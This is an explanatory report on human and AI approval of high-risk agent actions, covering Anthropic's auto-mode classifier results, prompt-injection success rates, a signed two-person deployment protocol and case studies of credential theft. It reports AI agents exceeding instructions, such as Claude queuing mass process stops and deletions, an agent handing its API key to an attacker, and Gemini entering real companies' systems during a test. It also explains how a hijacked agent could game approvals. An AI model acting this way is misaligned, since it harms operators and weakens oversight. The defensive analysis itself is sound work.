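The correlation between the people's misses and the classifier's is only about 0.09, far below the correlations among leading models. But people missed so many commands that requiring their approval as well would have reduced the share let through only from 11.0%, with the classifier alone, to 10.4%. If people had missed only 20% and the correlation had stayed the same, both would have missed about 3.3% of the commands.

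Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of this result, since they approved more than four out of five even at the start. They worked in a test environment with no projects of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product. The study does not show how well Marek would review two deployments a week if he were responsible for the outcome.

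### Summaries and time pressure

Marek can also make a poor decision while paying full attention. If the release agent writes "all safety tests passed" at the top of its request, he may never open the results. Anthropic withholds such statements from its classifier, and a person has at least as much reason not to rely on them. The approval page should get the test results from the evaluation store and list any failed or missing tests first. If it shows the agent's summary at all, it should label it as the agent's own. (What Marek's approval should cover is a separate matter.)

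An approver also needs enough time. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, 40 requests a day would take ten hours, so Marek would have to skip most of the checks. A company that gives him one hour a day for reviews should send him no more than four requests. Any excess requests should wait, because approving them automatically after a deadline would give an attacker a reason to flood the queue.

The company should test its human approvers the same way it tests its AI reviewers, by occasionally sending them a planted bad request that the deployment service will refuse to run. A few tests a year can't measure Marek's miss rate precisely, but they can reveal that he approved a model that had failed a safety test, which his approval rate would not show.

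### The case for AI reviewers

The best evidence for AI reviewers is the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. Its performance did not change with session length. In a real session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

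Outside testing provides some support, although Anthropic commissioned it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time when Codex's automatic reviewer was on. No attack succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks turned off, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

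Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A model also graded the harm.

There is a strong case for using an AI reviewer for the many small actions that don't justify a person's time. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff, few enough for the agent to find another way or ask.

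### The case for requiring a person

AI reviewers do worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the change's history.

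A release can raise the same kind of question. Ana might write "ship it once the evaluations are done", and one evaluation might finish with a failure. Marek can call to ask what she meant, while a reviewer that sees only the messages has to guess.

A model also gives an attacker a more predictable target. If he finds wording that fools the review agent, he can probably reuse it on every request that agent handles, and he may be able to rehearse on a copy of the model. People's mistakes overlap less than models' do. By Kohli's measure, human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three sets of test questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the annotators' majority view determined the correct answers, so most of them could never be wrong on the same question.

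Auto mode doesn't separate duties between the user and the agent. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, but a user can switch to another mode or run the command herself. The classifier can therefore stop many of the agent's mistakes, but not a user who wants to steal model weights.

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. This advice deserves some weight because a company that sells an automatic reviewer has little commercial reason to understate the product's abilities. However, none of the experiments here tested careful people on rare, important requests, so the benefit of requiring careful human review is less certain than the advice may suggest.

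For a model deployment, the company can use both an AI reviewer and a human one. The AI reviewer checks the request first, in a new conversation and with its own access to the test results. If it refuses, the release stops until a person has resolved the objection. If it approves, the request goes to Marek, but the AI's approval doesn't count toward the required number of human approvals. The company benefits from the AI reviewer's consistency, and two agents that share a blind spot can't release a model by themselves.

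## Approving one exact operation

Marek's approval protects the company only if the deployment service carries out the operation he examined. Suppose he approves giving a new model to 5% of customers, and the release agent then asks the deployment service to give it to 100%. If the service checks only that Marek approved a release that day, it will accept the request. To prevent this, approvers can sign the exact details of an operation, and the authorization server can issue a token that permits only that operation.

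In this example, the company requires approval from two of three people: Marek from engineering, and Ines and Tomas from the safety team.

### The request and the signatures

At 09:00 Ana tells the release agent to give the model atlas-7 to 5% of customers. The agent submits this request to an approval service, a program that neither Ana nor the agent can alter:

```json
{
  "operation": "deploy",
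  "target": "production",
  "parameters": {
    "model": "atlas-7",
    "customer_percent": 5,
    "safety_settings": "sha256:91d0...7be2"
  },
  "model_file": "sha256:4be1...c907",
  "requester": "ana@lab.example"
}
```

The values that begin with `sha256` are digests, or fingerprints of files. A full digest has 64 characters, but the listing shows only eight of them. Changing any part of a file changes its digest, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. One digest identifies the model file, and the other identifies the safety settings, such as which filters will check the model's answers.

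The approval service fetches the model file from the registry, computes its digest and looks up the test results for that digest. Approvers can't recognize a model from its 64-character digest, so they depend on this lookup. Without it, a hijacked agent could submit the digest of an untested build under the name atlas-7, and the later checks would ensure that the company deployed exactly that build.

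The service shows each approver the request, the test results and Ana's original instruction. Marek agrees, and his phone signs this statement:

```json
{
  "approver": "marek@lab.example",
  "request_digest": "sha256:c2f7...0a5d",
  "nonce": "f3a96c20d7184be5",
  "service": "https://deploy.lab.example",
  "exp": 1791367200
}
```

The request digest covers every field of the request, including Ana's name. The nonce is a random number that the approval service creates for this request and never uses again. The last two fields limit the approval to the deployment service and make it expire at 10:00 UTC.

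An extra space or a different order of fields would change the request's digest, so the company has to define one exact way of writing requests. Marek's phone should also compute the digest from the text it displays. If the phone received only a digest to sign, an intruder in the approval service could show him one release and have him sign another.

### From two approvals to one token

Ines signs at 09:22. The agent sends the request and both approvals to the authorization server, which makes four checks:

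1. It recomputes the request's digest and confirms that both approvals contain it, along with the same nonce, service and expiry.
2. It verifies each signature with the approver's registered public key.
3. It confirms that the approvers are two different people on the current list, and that neither is Ana or someone who controls the release agent.
4. It confirms that the approvals have not expired and that it has never issued a token for this nonce.

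It then marks the nonce as used and issues a token at 09:24, valid for two minutes:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.lab.example",
  "sub": "ana@lab.example",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://auth.lab.example",
    "sub": "release-agent"
  },
  "client_id": "release-platform",
  "aud": "https://deploy.lab.example",
  "iat": 1791365040,
  "exp": 1791365160,
  "jti": "5d08e1b7a36c",
  "txn": "f3a96c20d7184be5",
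  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "https://lab.example/model-deployment",
      "actions": ["deploy"],
      "target": "production",
      "model": "atlas-7",
      "customer_percent": 5,
      "safety_settings": "sha256:91d0...7be2",
      "model_file": "sha256:4be1...c907"
    }
  ],
  "cnf": {
    "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I"
  }
}
```

The `authorization_details` field contains the approved operation, and `txn` links the token to the approvals through their nonce.

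### Executing the operation once

The deployment service checks the token as usual, including its audience, and compares the agent's request with the approved details. It records the token's identifier as used, recomputes the digests of the model file and the safety settings, and deploys the model. It then sends the request, the approvals and the result to the security team's log.

The deployment service should download the model once, to storage that nobody else can write to, then check and deploy that same copy. If it computes the digest of the registry's copy and then downloads the file again to deploy it, someone can replace the file in between. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a related flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.111, which could run a project's code before the user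 had accepted a dialog asking whether to trust the project.

Reading a one-terabyte model at two gigabytes a second takes more than eight minutes, so the token's two-minute limit should be the deadline for starting the operation. Alternatively, the service can fetch and check the file while the approvers are still reviewing. Either way, before switching customers to the new model, the service should confirm that nobody has withdrawn an approval.

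If the company runs three copies of the deployment service and each keeps its own list of used tokens, the agent can use a single-use token three times. The copies need one shared list, and each must check and update it in a single step. Otherwise, two copies could both accept the token if they check the list before either marks it as used.

If the service crashes after recording the token but before finishing the operation, the agent can't simply try again. It has to check what happened, and the approvers may have to sign a new request. That is better than risking a second payment or a second copy of the weights.

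| Failure | Field that stops it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes 5% to 100% before it gets a token | `request_digest` | Authorization server |
| The agent changes 5% to 100% afterwards | `authorization_details` | Deployment service |
| Someone replaces the model file but keeps its name | `model_file` | Deployment service |
| Someone turns off a safety filter after approval | `safety_settings` | Deployment service |
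| The agent uses the approvals to get a second token | `nonce` | Authorization server |
| The agent sends the same token twice | `jti` | Deployment service |
| The agent uses the approvals to get a token for another service | `service` | Authorization server |
| The agent presents the token at another service | `aud` | The other service |
| Ana approves her own request | `requester`, compared with `approver` | Authorization server |
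| The agent saves the approvals for next week | `exp` in the approval | Authorization server |
| A thief copies the token | `cnf` | Deployment service |

This arrangement still depends entirely on the authorization server, because anyone who steals its signing key can forge a token for any deployment. The company can reduce that dependence by having the agent send the two approvals with the token, so the deployment service can verify their signatures itself. A thief with the server's key would then also need two approvers' keys. This works only if the deployment service gets its list of approvers' public keys from somewhere that the authorization server's administrators can't edit.

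A one-time number gives much less protection when it isn't tied to a specific operation. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a website that shows an agent a 32-digit random number at login. The agent uses that number and a secret key to compute a proof that can't be replayed. But the login opens a session of up to two hours for a highly trusted agent, or five minutes for one with low trust, and during that session the agent can make any request that the user's settings allow.

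### Rich authorization requests

The `authorization_details` field, which carries the approved operation, comes from an existing standard, RFC 9396. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell created it in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* because a scope can express "read the user's profile" but not "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". Each entry has a type that determines which other fields it may contain. The authorization server must reject an entry with an unknown field, so a hijacked agent can't add an undefined field such as `"skip_tests": true` that the approval page might not display.

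An entry that lists several actions and several locations permits every action at every location, just as an ordinary token permits every scope at every audience. For a high-impact operation, the company should therefore allow only one value in each field and use a separate entry for each operation.

Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that there is no standard way to tell whether one request is for less authority than another, because the answer depends on what the fields mean. Deploying to 3% of customers instead of 5% is a smaller step, but running three safety filters instead of five is more dangerous. Exact approval avoids this problem because the server only has to check whether two requests are identical.

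The standard also lets the authorization server add details during approval, such as the bank account a user selects for a payment. With signed approvals, these details have to be added before the first person signs, or the digest will no longer match.

In the ordinary OAuth process, the details of the request pass through the user's browser, where the user can change them. If that matters, the client must sign the request or send it directly to the authorization server.

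RFC 9396 doesn't require several approvers or single-use tokens. In one of its examples, the token for a payment lasts an hour and comes with a refresh token, so the payment service would need its own way to prevent a second transfer. The company has to add the quorum, the nonce and the record of used tokens itself.

Agents also need to know which details a service requires. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard way for a service to signal that a client's token lacks the necessary details. If the release agent called the deployment service without an approval, it could learn from the reply what to submit to the approvers.

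### Approval on a separate device

Marek is probably not looking at the agent's screen when it needs his approval. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) standardized CIBA, a process in which a request starts on one device and the user consents on another. The client contacts the identity provider directly, without going through the user's browser. According to Apereo's *OpenID Connect* documentation, the provider immediately returns an identifier for the request and authenticates the user in the background.

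A CIBA request can include `authorization_details`, so Marek's phone can show him the model, the target and the share of customers. Malware on his laptop can't change what the phone displays, but an intruder who controls the approval service can make it show false details.

Implementers can also send a sentence for the user to read. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires a human-readable statement of purpose in its version of CIBA. A sentence such as "Approve the atlas-7 release" helps Marek recognize the request but leaves out the customer share and safety settings. His phone should also display the structured fields, and the agent should not write the sentence.

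CIBA covers one user at a time, so to collect a quorum, the company has to send each approver a request and count the answers. NHI Mgmt Group summarizes a design by the vendor Scramble ID that tracks the count with five states: pending, partial, approved, denied and expired. Only "approved" permits execution, and one refusal ends the request. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but explicit states would prevent a common programming error, in which a service acts as soon as it finds any approval.

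With CIBA alone, the company also relies on the identity provider to report truthfully that Marek agreed. An intruder who controls the provider could fake his consent. The company may accept that risk for routine changes, but for copying weights, a signature from a key held only on Marek's phone is much better evidence that he agreed.

### Large actions in small pieces

Exact approval covers one request at a time, so an attacker has a reason to make many small requests. If the company requires two approvals only for increases of more than five percentage points, the agent can raise atlas-7's share of customers by four points 25 times and reach everyone without those approvals. Surapani and colleagues call a limit on combined effects an aggregation bound, and identify the lack of such limits as one of two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

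For a release, the company can require approval for any change that would put the model in use by more than 5% of customers, however small the increase. Data exports are harder to control. A limit for each agent fails if ten agents each copy a tenth of the weights, so the company should limit the total exported for each model across all agents. Even then, a limit of 10 gigabytes a day gives the company time to notice the copying but doesn't prevent it, because someone could still export a one-terabyte model in 100 days.

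Anthropic uses a control of this kind. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preliminary limits on the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The company expects to lower these limits until it is very hard to steal the weights before being detected. The paper gives no rates, but copying one terabyte would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second and nearly 12 days at one megabyte a second. The limits only work because weights are so large, and they would not protect a file of safety settings, which is small enough to copy or change in an instant.

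### Administrators and people who write the rules

An administrator with direct access to the production machines can put a different model on them without contacting the deployment service. The company can configure the machines to load only models that the deployment service has signed, but whoever administers that setting can change it. A separate program can at least detect the bypass by computing the digest of the model on each machine once a day and looking for a matching approval in the security team's log. If it finds none, it alerts people who don't report to the administrator.

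Marek could also change the rules by reducing the quorum from two approvals to one at 09:10, then approving a release alone at 09:12. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author. One of these systems, Open Agent Passport, cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, but that result doesn't apply to an attacker who can loosen the policy.

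Dual authorization for rule changes would stop him, provided the old quorum applies. To make this safer, the company can delay every rule change by a day so that other approvers have time to object. It can also include a digest of the current rules in each request, so that approvals collected under one set of rules don't count under another.

Honest authors also make mistakes. In another study that Rashidi covers, researchers tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code and found that 69.0% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. Approving one exact operation is easier to get right than listing every operation to forbid, but someone still has to decide which operations need approval. If the company lists the routine operations and requires approval for the rest, a forgotten entry causes a delay rather than an unapproved release.

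### Approvals that expire in a queue

If Marek signs at 09:05 and Ines doesn't see the request until 10:05, it has expired and both must start again. Even when they sign in time, a two-minute token will expire if the deployment service has a 20-minute queue. The agent can avoid this by joining the queue first and collecting the token when its turn comes, so that only the approvals have to last through the wait. This is better than extending all such tokens to an hour, which an engineer may be tempted to do.

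Long-lasting approvals are risky because the facts behind them can change. Suppose Marek and Ines sign approvals that are valid until 10:00, and a slow safety test then fails at 09:40. Before issuing a token, the authorization server should therefore confirm that the test results are still the ones the approvers saw.

If a request expires, approvers should have to sign it again, with no automatic extension. NHI Mgmt Group suggests that companies review expired and refused requests, since they may show that the time limit is unrealistic or that approvers are overloaded.

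### Emergency access

Approvers can authorize one engineer in advance to return to an earlier version in an emergency. When Marek and Ines approve atlas-7, they can also sign an approval to return to atlas-6, which the engineer on duty can use once within the next 30 days without waking anyone. If the company finds a safety fault in atlas-6 in the meantime, it cancels the approval's nonce.

Other emergencies need an operation that nobody foresaw, perhaps while the authorization server is down. Companies usually keep a "break-glass" account for this, which bypasses the normal process. If the account depends on the same identity provider as everything else, it will fail in the same outage. If it is an administrator account with its password kept in a safe, anyone who opens the safe has all the administrator's permissions.

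Signed approvals allow a safer emergency route. The deployment service keeps the approvers' public keys and, during a declared outage of the authorization server, accepts two signed approvals without a token. It checks the digests and keeps its own list of used nonces. An attacker who disables the authorization server to open this route would still need signatures from two approvers.

If nobody else answers, the company still needs an audited override that one person can use. Its credential should work at one service and expire within minutes. NHI Mgmt Group lists activating break-glass access among the actions that deserve two approvals. That is sensible for an account with broad powers, but it would block the override when only one person is available. The company has to choose between the risk of misuse and the risk of a lockout before an emergency happens. It should also test the override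 regularly and replace the credential after each use, and someone other than the user should review what they did.

### How Anthropic controls access to model weights

Anthropic requires multi-party approval for access to its own model weights, as part of the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections it activated in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get authorization from a second party at the time of the request. The access ends automatically after a limited period. Anthropic's page of policy updates still lists the October 2024 plan behind this measure, which was to use multi-party authorization to end persistent, high-privilege access to weights (Anthropic, 2026).

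This measure approves a person's access for a period, whereas the release protocol approves one operation. Anthropic doesn't specify what an employee may do with the weights during that period. If the access includes reading the weights file, someone who gets approval to fix a fault could also try to copy the model, and other controls would have to stop them.

Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 must withstand. It defines them as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Before May 2025, the policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The two-party rule still makes theft harder for an employee with access, since a colleague has to authorize each request. But it most clearly helps against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account.

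Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks in 2025. It didn't specify which controls had exceptions or how many.

### Releases and safety settings

Anthropic gives less detail about approval for releases. For code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, it requires additional reviews of some changes, assigns teams to own critical parts and has authors sign their changes cryptographically. The signature shows who made a change, but it doesn't involve a second person as the review does.

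Claude helps review routine changes, including minor updates to changes that a reviewer has already approved. If these updates get less scrutiny than the original change, an attacker will put the harmful line in the update. Under the release protocol, any update produces a new digest and needs new signatures. This would be slow for ordinary code but is reasonable for the code that enforces approvals.

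Outside companies that host Anthropic's models must have multi-party code review and approval controls for model deployments. Anthropic doesn't state how many people must approve a deployment or whether they approve an exact file.

Anthropic can exempt vetted customers from some of the classifiers that block dangerous answers. It describes how it vets these customers but not how many employees must agree to an exemption. A company should treat changes to safety settings like releases, because they can alter a public model within minutes, as the unauthorized change to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok did in 2025.

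Controls on model weights also don't cover people who use a model without copying it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. A few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the classifiers that block biological material. The two-party rule did not apply because nobody took model weights.

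Anthropic has rewritten its safety policy since 2025 but kept the ASL-3 protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the February 2026 version commits the company to at least that level of protection for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) allows specific tools and methods to change as long as the protections stay at least as rigorous, so the company could replace two-party control with something it considers equally strong.

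The roadmap also sets a target of January 2027 for central records of all critical AI development. AI systems would search these records for suspicious behavior by people and other AI systems. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that such goals are not commitments. These documents come from a single company, so they don't show how common multi-party approval is among AI developers.

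### RAND's security levels

In 2024 the research organization RAND proposed a scale for comparing such protections. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels by the attackers that a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-level hacking organizations in their standard operations |
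| 5 | The most capable of those organizations in their top-priority operations |

RAND considered level 5 impossible at the time and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Like RAND's third level, ASL-3 covers organized cybercrime, but it excludes the insiders with the best access to the weights.

Dual authorization helps most at level 3, where an attacker is likely to have one stolen account or one dishonest employee. A state may be able to hack or coerce two approvers, so a company that wants to reach the higher levels needs barriers that don't depend on anyone's approval, such as limits on outgoing data.

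### What outsiders can verify

Anthropic's use of two-party control is public, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. Anthropic reports several security certifications, some of which required audits. It also says that outside auditors suggested important improvements to its early ASL-3 design, but it doesn't list them.

Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports has begun with risks from automated research. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section of the February 2026 report, but Anthropic placed model weight security in another section, on chemical and biological weapons. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, even the section it reviewed relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, so it saw more than the public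 could, but it still depended on what Anthropic provided.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The public version of the roadmap is redacted, partly to avoid helping attackers. That is a legitimate reason, but it means only employees, the board and the trust can read the whole plan.

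Signed approvals would let an auditor use the approvers' public keys to confirm that every deployment in the log has two valid signatures over the right digest. She would also have to check that the keys belong to two real people and that the log is complete. To test the log's completeness, she could choose production machines at random, compute the digests of their models and look for the matching approvals.

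She could also try to cause the failures in the table herself, for example by changing a parameter after the second signature or sending a token twice. If a company published how many such attempts its auditors made and how many succeeded, outsiders could judge the control without learning anything that would help a thief.

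## Which controls would have changed recorded incidents

An auditor can stage only the attacks she thinks of. Published reports of intrusions add attacks that people have carried out, so she can also examine which controls would have hindered them.

In this section, "prevented" means that the attackers' route would have failed, and "reduced" means that they would have got less or lost access sooner. Each verdict is an inference from published accounts and assumes that the attackers would not have changed their plans. This assumption makes the controls look more effective, because an attacker who fails with one credential may look for another.

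### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts at other services, such as Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. Attackers stole those tokens.

Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Google's investigation dated the resulting data theft from August 8 to at least August 18 and found no vulnerability in Salesforce's platform. On August 20 Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but did not mention that they had been stolen. Google disclosed the theft on August 26. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

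The attackers had refresh tokens, so a shorter life for access tokens would have made almost no difference, but a time limit on the refresh tokens might have. The law firm McDermott reports in *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* that the attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025. If they copied the tokens by the end of June, at least 39 days passed before the data theft began, so with a 30-day limit every copy would have expired by then. That limit would have required an administrator at each customer to log in every month.

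Rotation, in which each refresh token works only once, could have achieved the same without the logins. If Drift had renewed a customer's connection once in July, a copy the attackers made in June would already have counted as used. Trying to use it in August would have failed and cut off the connection, and hundreds of customers losing Drift at once would have been hard to overlook. If the attackers copied the tokens just before using them, rotation would only have stopped the theft at Drift's next renewal. The IETF's guidance would probably not have required rotation here, because Drift ran on Salesloft's servers and so was not a public client.

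Audience binding would have made no difference, because the attackers appear to have used each token at the service that had issued it. On August 9 they also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Wiz, a cloud security company, notes that these mailboxes had Drift's email integration set up, so Salesloft presumably held separate tokens for Google.

Holder binding might have prevented the theft, but only if it covered the credential that Drift used to renew its tokens. DPoP does not tie a server-side client's refresh tokens to a key, because the client already has to authenticate to renew them. A thief with a refresh token and the client's password could therefore request access tokens bound to his own key. If Drift had authenticated with a private key in a security module, the copied tokens would have been useless outside Salesloft's systems, although an attacker still inside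 those systems could have used the module to sign.

ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) describes attackers taking large volumes of data about support cases, accounts, users and sales. A second approver could not have checked every record that a chatbot reads, but if Salesforce customers had required approval for bulk exports by an outside application, the attackers would have had to read the data slowly or request approval. The attackers also deleted their query jobs to make detection less likely. Under separation of duties, an application that runs queries could not also delete the record of them.

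The attackers searched the stolen records for other credentials, including Amazon's long-term access keys, which begin with "AKIA". Amazon's temporary keys begin with "ASIA" and expire within hours or a day or two, so customers who had pasted them into a support case would have faced little risk by August. Short lifetimes would not have stopped the theft, but they could have limited the damage that followed.

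### Five minutes from search to vault, disclosed November 2026

On November 5, 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* described attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. An application's secret is the password it uses to request tokens, so anyone who has the secret can act as the application inside the organization that runs it.

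In the case that took five minutes from search to theft, the vault was Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and keys. According to GitGuardian's account, published by Help Net Security, the agent found a leaked secret, signed in to Microsoft's identity service as the application and began requesting data. Some requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but the agent succeeded with the right one about 28 seconds later.

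Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that the attackers took vault secrets, storage keys and keys for AI services across the wider campaign, which began in August. The victim in the five-minute case is unnamed, so its losses cannot be estimated. Five minutes was the time in one observed case, not an average, according to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026).

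Most accounts connect this case with ARTEX, which appeared on GitHub in July 2026, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* objects that Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general. The verdicts on the controls are the same either way.

A five-minute access token would not have helped, because the agent had the application's secret and could request another token whenever it needed one. Audience binding would have failed because the agent could ask for a token addressed to the vault. Binding the token to its holder would also have failed, because an agent with the secret can create its own key and receive a token bound to it.

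These controls have to apply to the secret itself. If the secret had expired before the agent's search, the sign-in would have failed, but the age of the leak is unknown. A stronger remedy is to replace such secrets with managed identities, Microsoft's form of workload identity. Microsoft's guidance, as reported by Infobae, is to do this wherever a service supports them. This would have prevented the intrusion because developers would have had no secret to publish by accident.

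Faster revocation would have been less effective. Even if a team had been alerted at sign-in and had disabled the application ten minutes later, the first data would already have left.

A second approver would probably have made no difference, because applications read from vaults automatically, often many times an hour. A company could require approval before an application reads a vault from an unfamiliar place, or before anyone reads the few secrets that control everything else. Either rule might have stopped the agent, but both are much narrower than general dual authorization.

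### ConnectWise, October 2026

An approver would have mattered more in a related attack. In October 2026, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state obtained credentials for cloud applications made by ConnectWise, which sells software to companies that manage other companies' computers. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the group used ARTEX and that it is uncertain how the group obtained the credentials.

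The group also tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts, but all of its more than 151,000 attempts failed. The application credentials worked without a user logging in, and the agents used four of them to sign in to customers' systems more than 200 times in under four minutes. The security firm Huntress counted almost 1,000 organizations with sign-in activity from the attackers' address, and the sign-ins succeeded at more than 300 of them.

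In one organization, Huntress saw an application add itself to the Global Administrator role, which controls almost everything in a Microsoft account. The attackers also added new secrets that would not expire until 2028. Once they had done so, a short lifetime for the original credential would have achieved little, because the new secrets gave them two years of access.

Granting an administrator role is rare, powerful and easy to recognize, so it suits dual authorization. If each customer had required a second person to approve new administrators and new application secrets, the attackers could still have read whatever the ConnectWise applications were allowed to read, but they could not have widened or extended their access this way. The agents' speed would not have helped, because each request would have waited for a person to answer it.

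Audience binding usually limits where a token works, but a company can also limit where the credential that obtains tokens works. One ConnectWise application credential worked at many customers. A separate credential for each customer would have reduced the harm if ConnectWise had stored them in different places, but an intruder could have taken hundreds at once from a single database.

Holder binding with a private key that never leaves ConnectWise's hardware would have stopped the attackers from using copied credentials on their own machines. It would have helped less if the attackers controlled ConnectWise's servers.

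### METR's model key, March 2026

METR (2026) describes a theft it suffered in March. A researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and had meant to put the server's web page behind a Google login. The application, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently disabled the login and left the application open to anyone on the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching newly registered websites for names related to AI.

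The attacker asked an agent on the server for its API key, and the agent revealed it. He also added his own login key so that he could return. Over three weeks, he used the stolen API key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR therefore lost little money, though the developer still had to supply the computing.

If he spent the credits evenly, he used about $28,600 worth a day, or $1,200 an hour, so a copied one-hour token would have been worth at most $1,200. But his login key let him go back to the server for each new token, so a short token lifetime alone might have saved almost nothing. He would have lost access only when METR found the server and shut it down, which is roughly what happened.

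Workload identity would have helped more because the server was the researcher's own. Unless someone had written a rule for it, the server would have received no METR token for the attacker to steal. METR has since tightened its policy on putting its credentials on outside machines and shortened the credentials' lifetimes.

Audience binding would have changed nothing, because the attacker used the key for its intended purpose. An existing limit on the key's access did contain the harm. METR keeps separate credentials for public and unreleased models, and the researcher had no access to the credentials for unreleased models. If one key had covered both, the attacker could have used the unreleased models too.

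Holder binding would have reduced the theft slightly. The attacker could not have used a copied key outside the server, but could still have sent requests through the server or had its agents make them. A credential broker would have kept the key out of the agent's reach, but it has the same weakness.

A reviewer could have checked the website before it went online, although no one could approve every call to a model. METR now requires a security review before a researcher puts an application on the public internet. Such a review would have prevented the theft if the reviewer had noticed the flaw, but they might have missed it because the site was supposed to require a login and the login failed without warning.

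A spending limit would have been more reliable. At the average rate of spending, a $50,000 limit would have stopped the attacker in less than two days. METR says it could not set one on this kind of key, and that its staff were so used to heavy use and strange errors that the theft did not stand out. It has since added spending alerts where it can.

### Google's Gemini test, May 2026

In May 2026 the Israeli firm Irregular tested how well Google's Gemini could attack a fictional company's computer systems. The test was supposed to run without internet access. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Irregular had left the connection open by mistake, and the fictional company had the same name as a real one.

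Gemini entered the systems of three real companies. It guessed a password at one. At the other two, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, it searched the web and found working credentials in public code. Google confirmed the events in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. It said Gemini did no damage and stopped each time it recognized that the company was real. The accounts omit how long the model took and what kind of credentials it found.

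If those credentials had been tokens that lasted at most an hour, they would almost certainly have expired before Gemini found them, unless someone had published them less than an hour earlier. Holder binding would also have stopped Gemini from using them, provided the developers had not published the private keys along with the tokens. Audience binding would have made no difference if Gemini used each credential at the service it belonged to, as seems likely.

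None of this applies to the guessed password. A limit on failed attempts or a login that also requires a physical key would have helped.

A columnist for SC Media argues that the case "was never really an AI story" because anyone could have used the exposed credentials. That is true of the two companies whose credentials were public, but it leaves out Irregular, whose test started the attack. Irregular directed a capable agent at a real company's name over an open connection, so the outcome depended on the model's judgment. Google's account suggests that this judgment worked, but only after the model had gained access.

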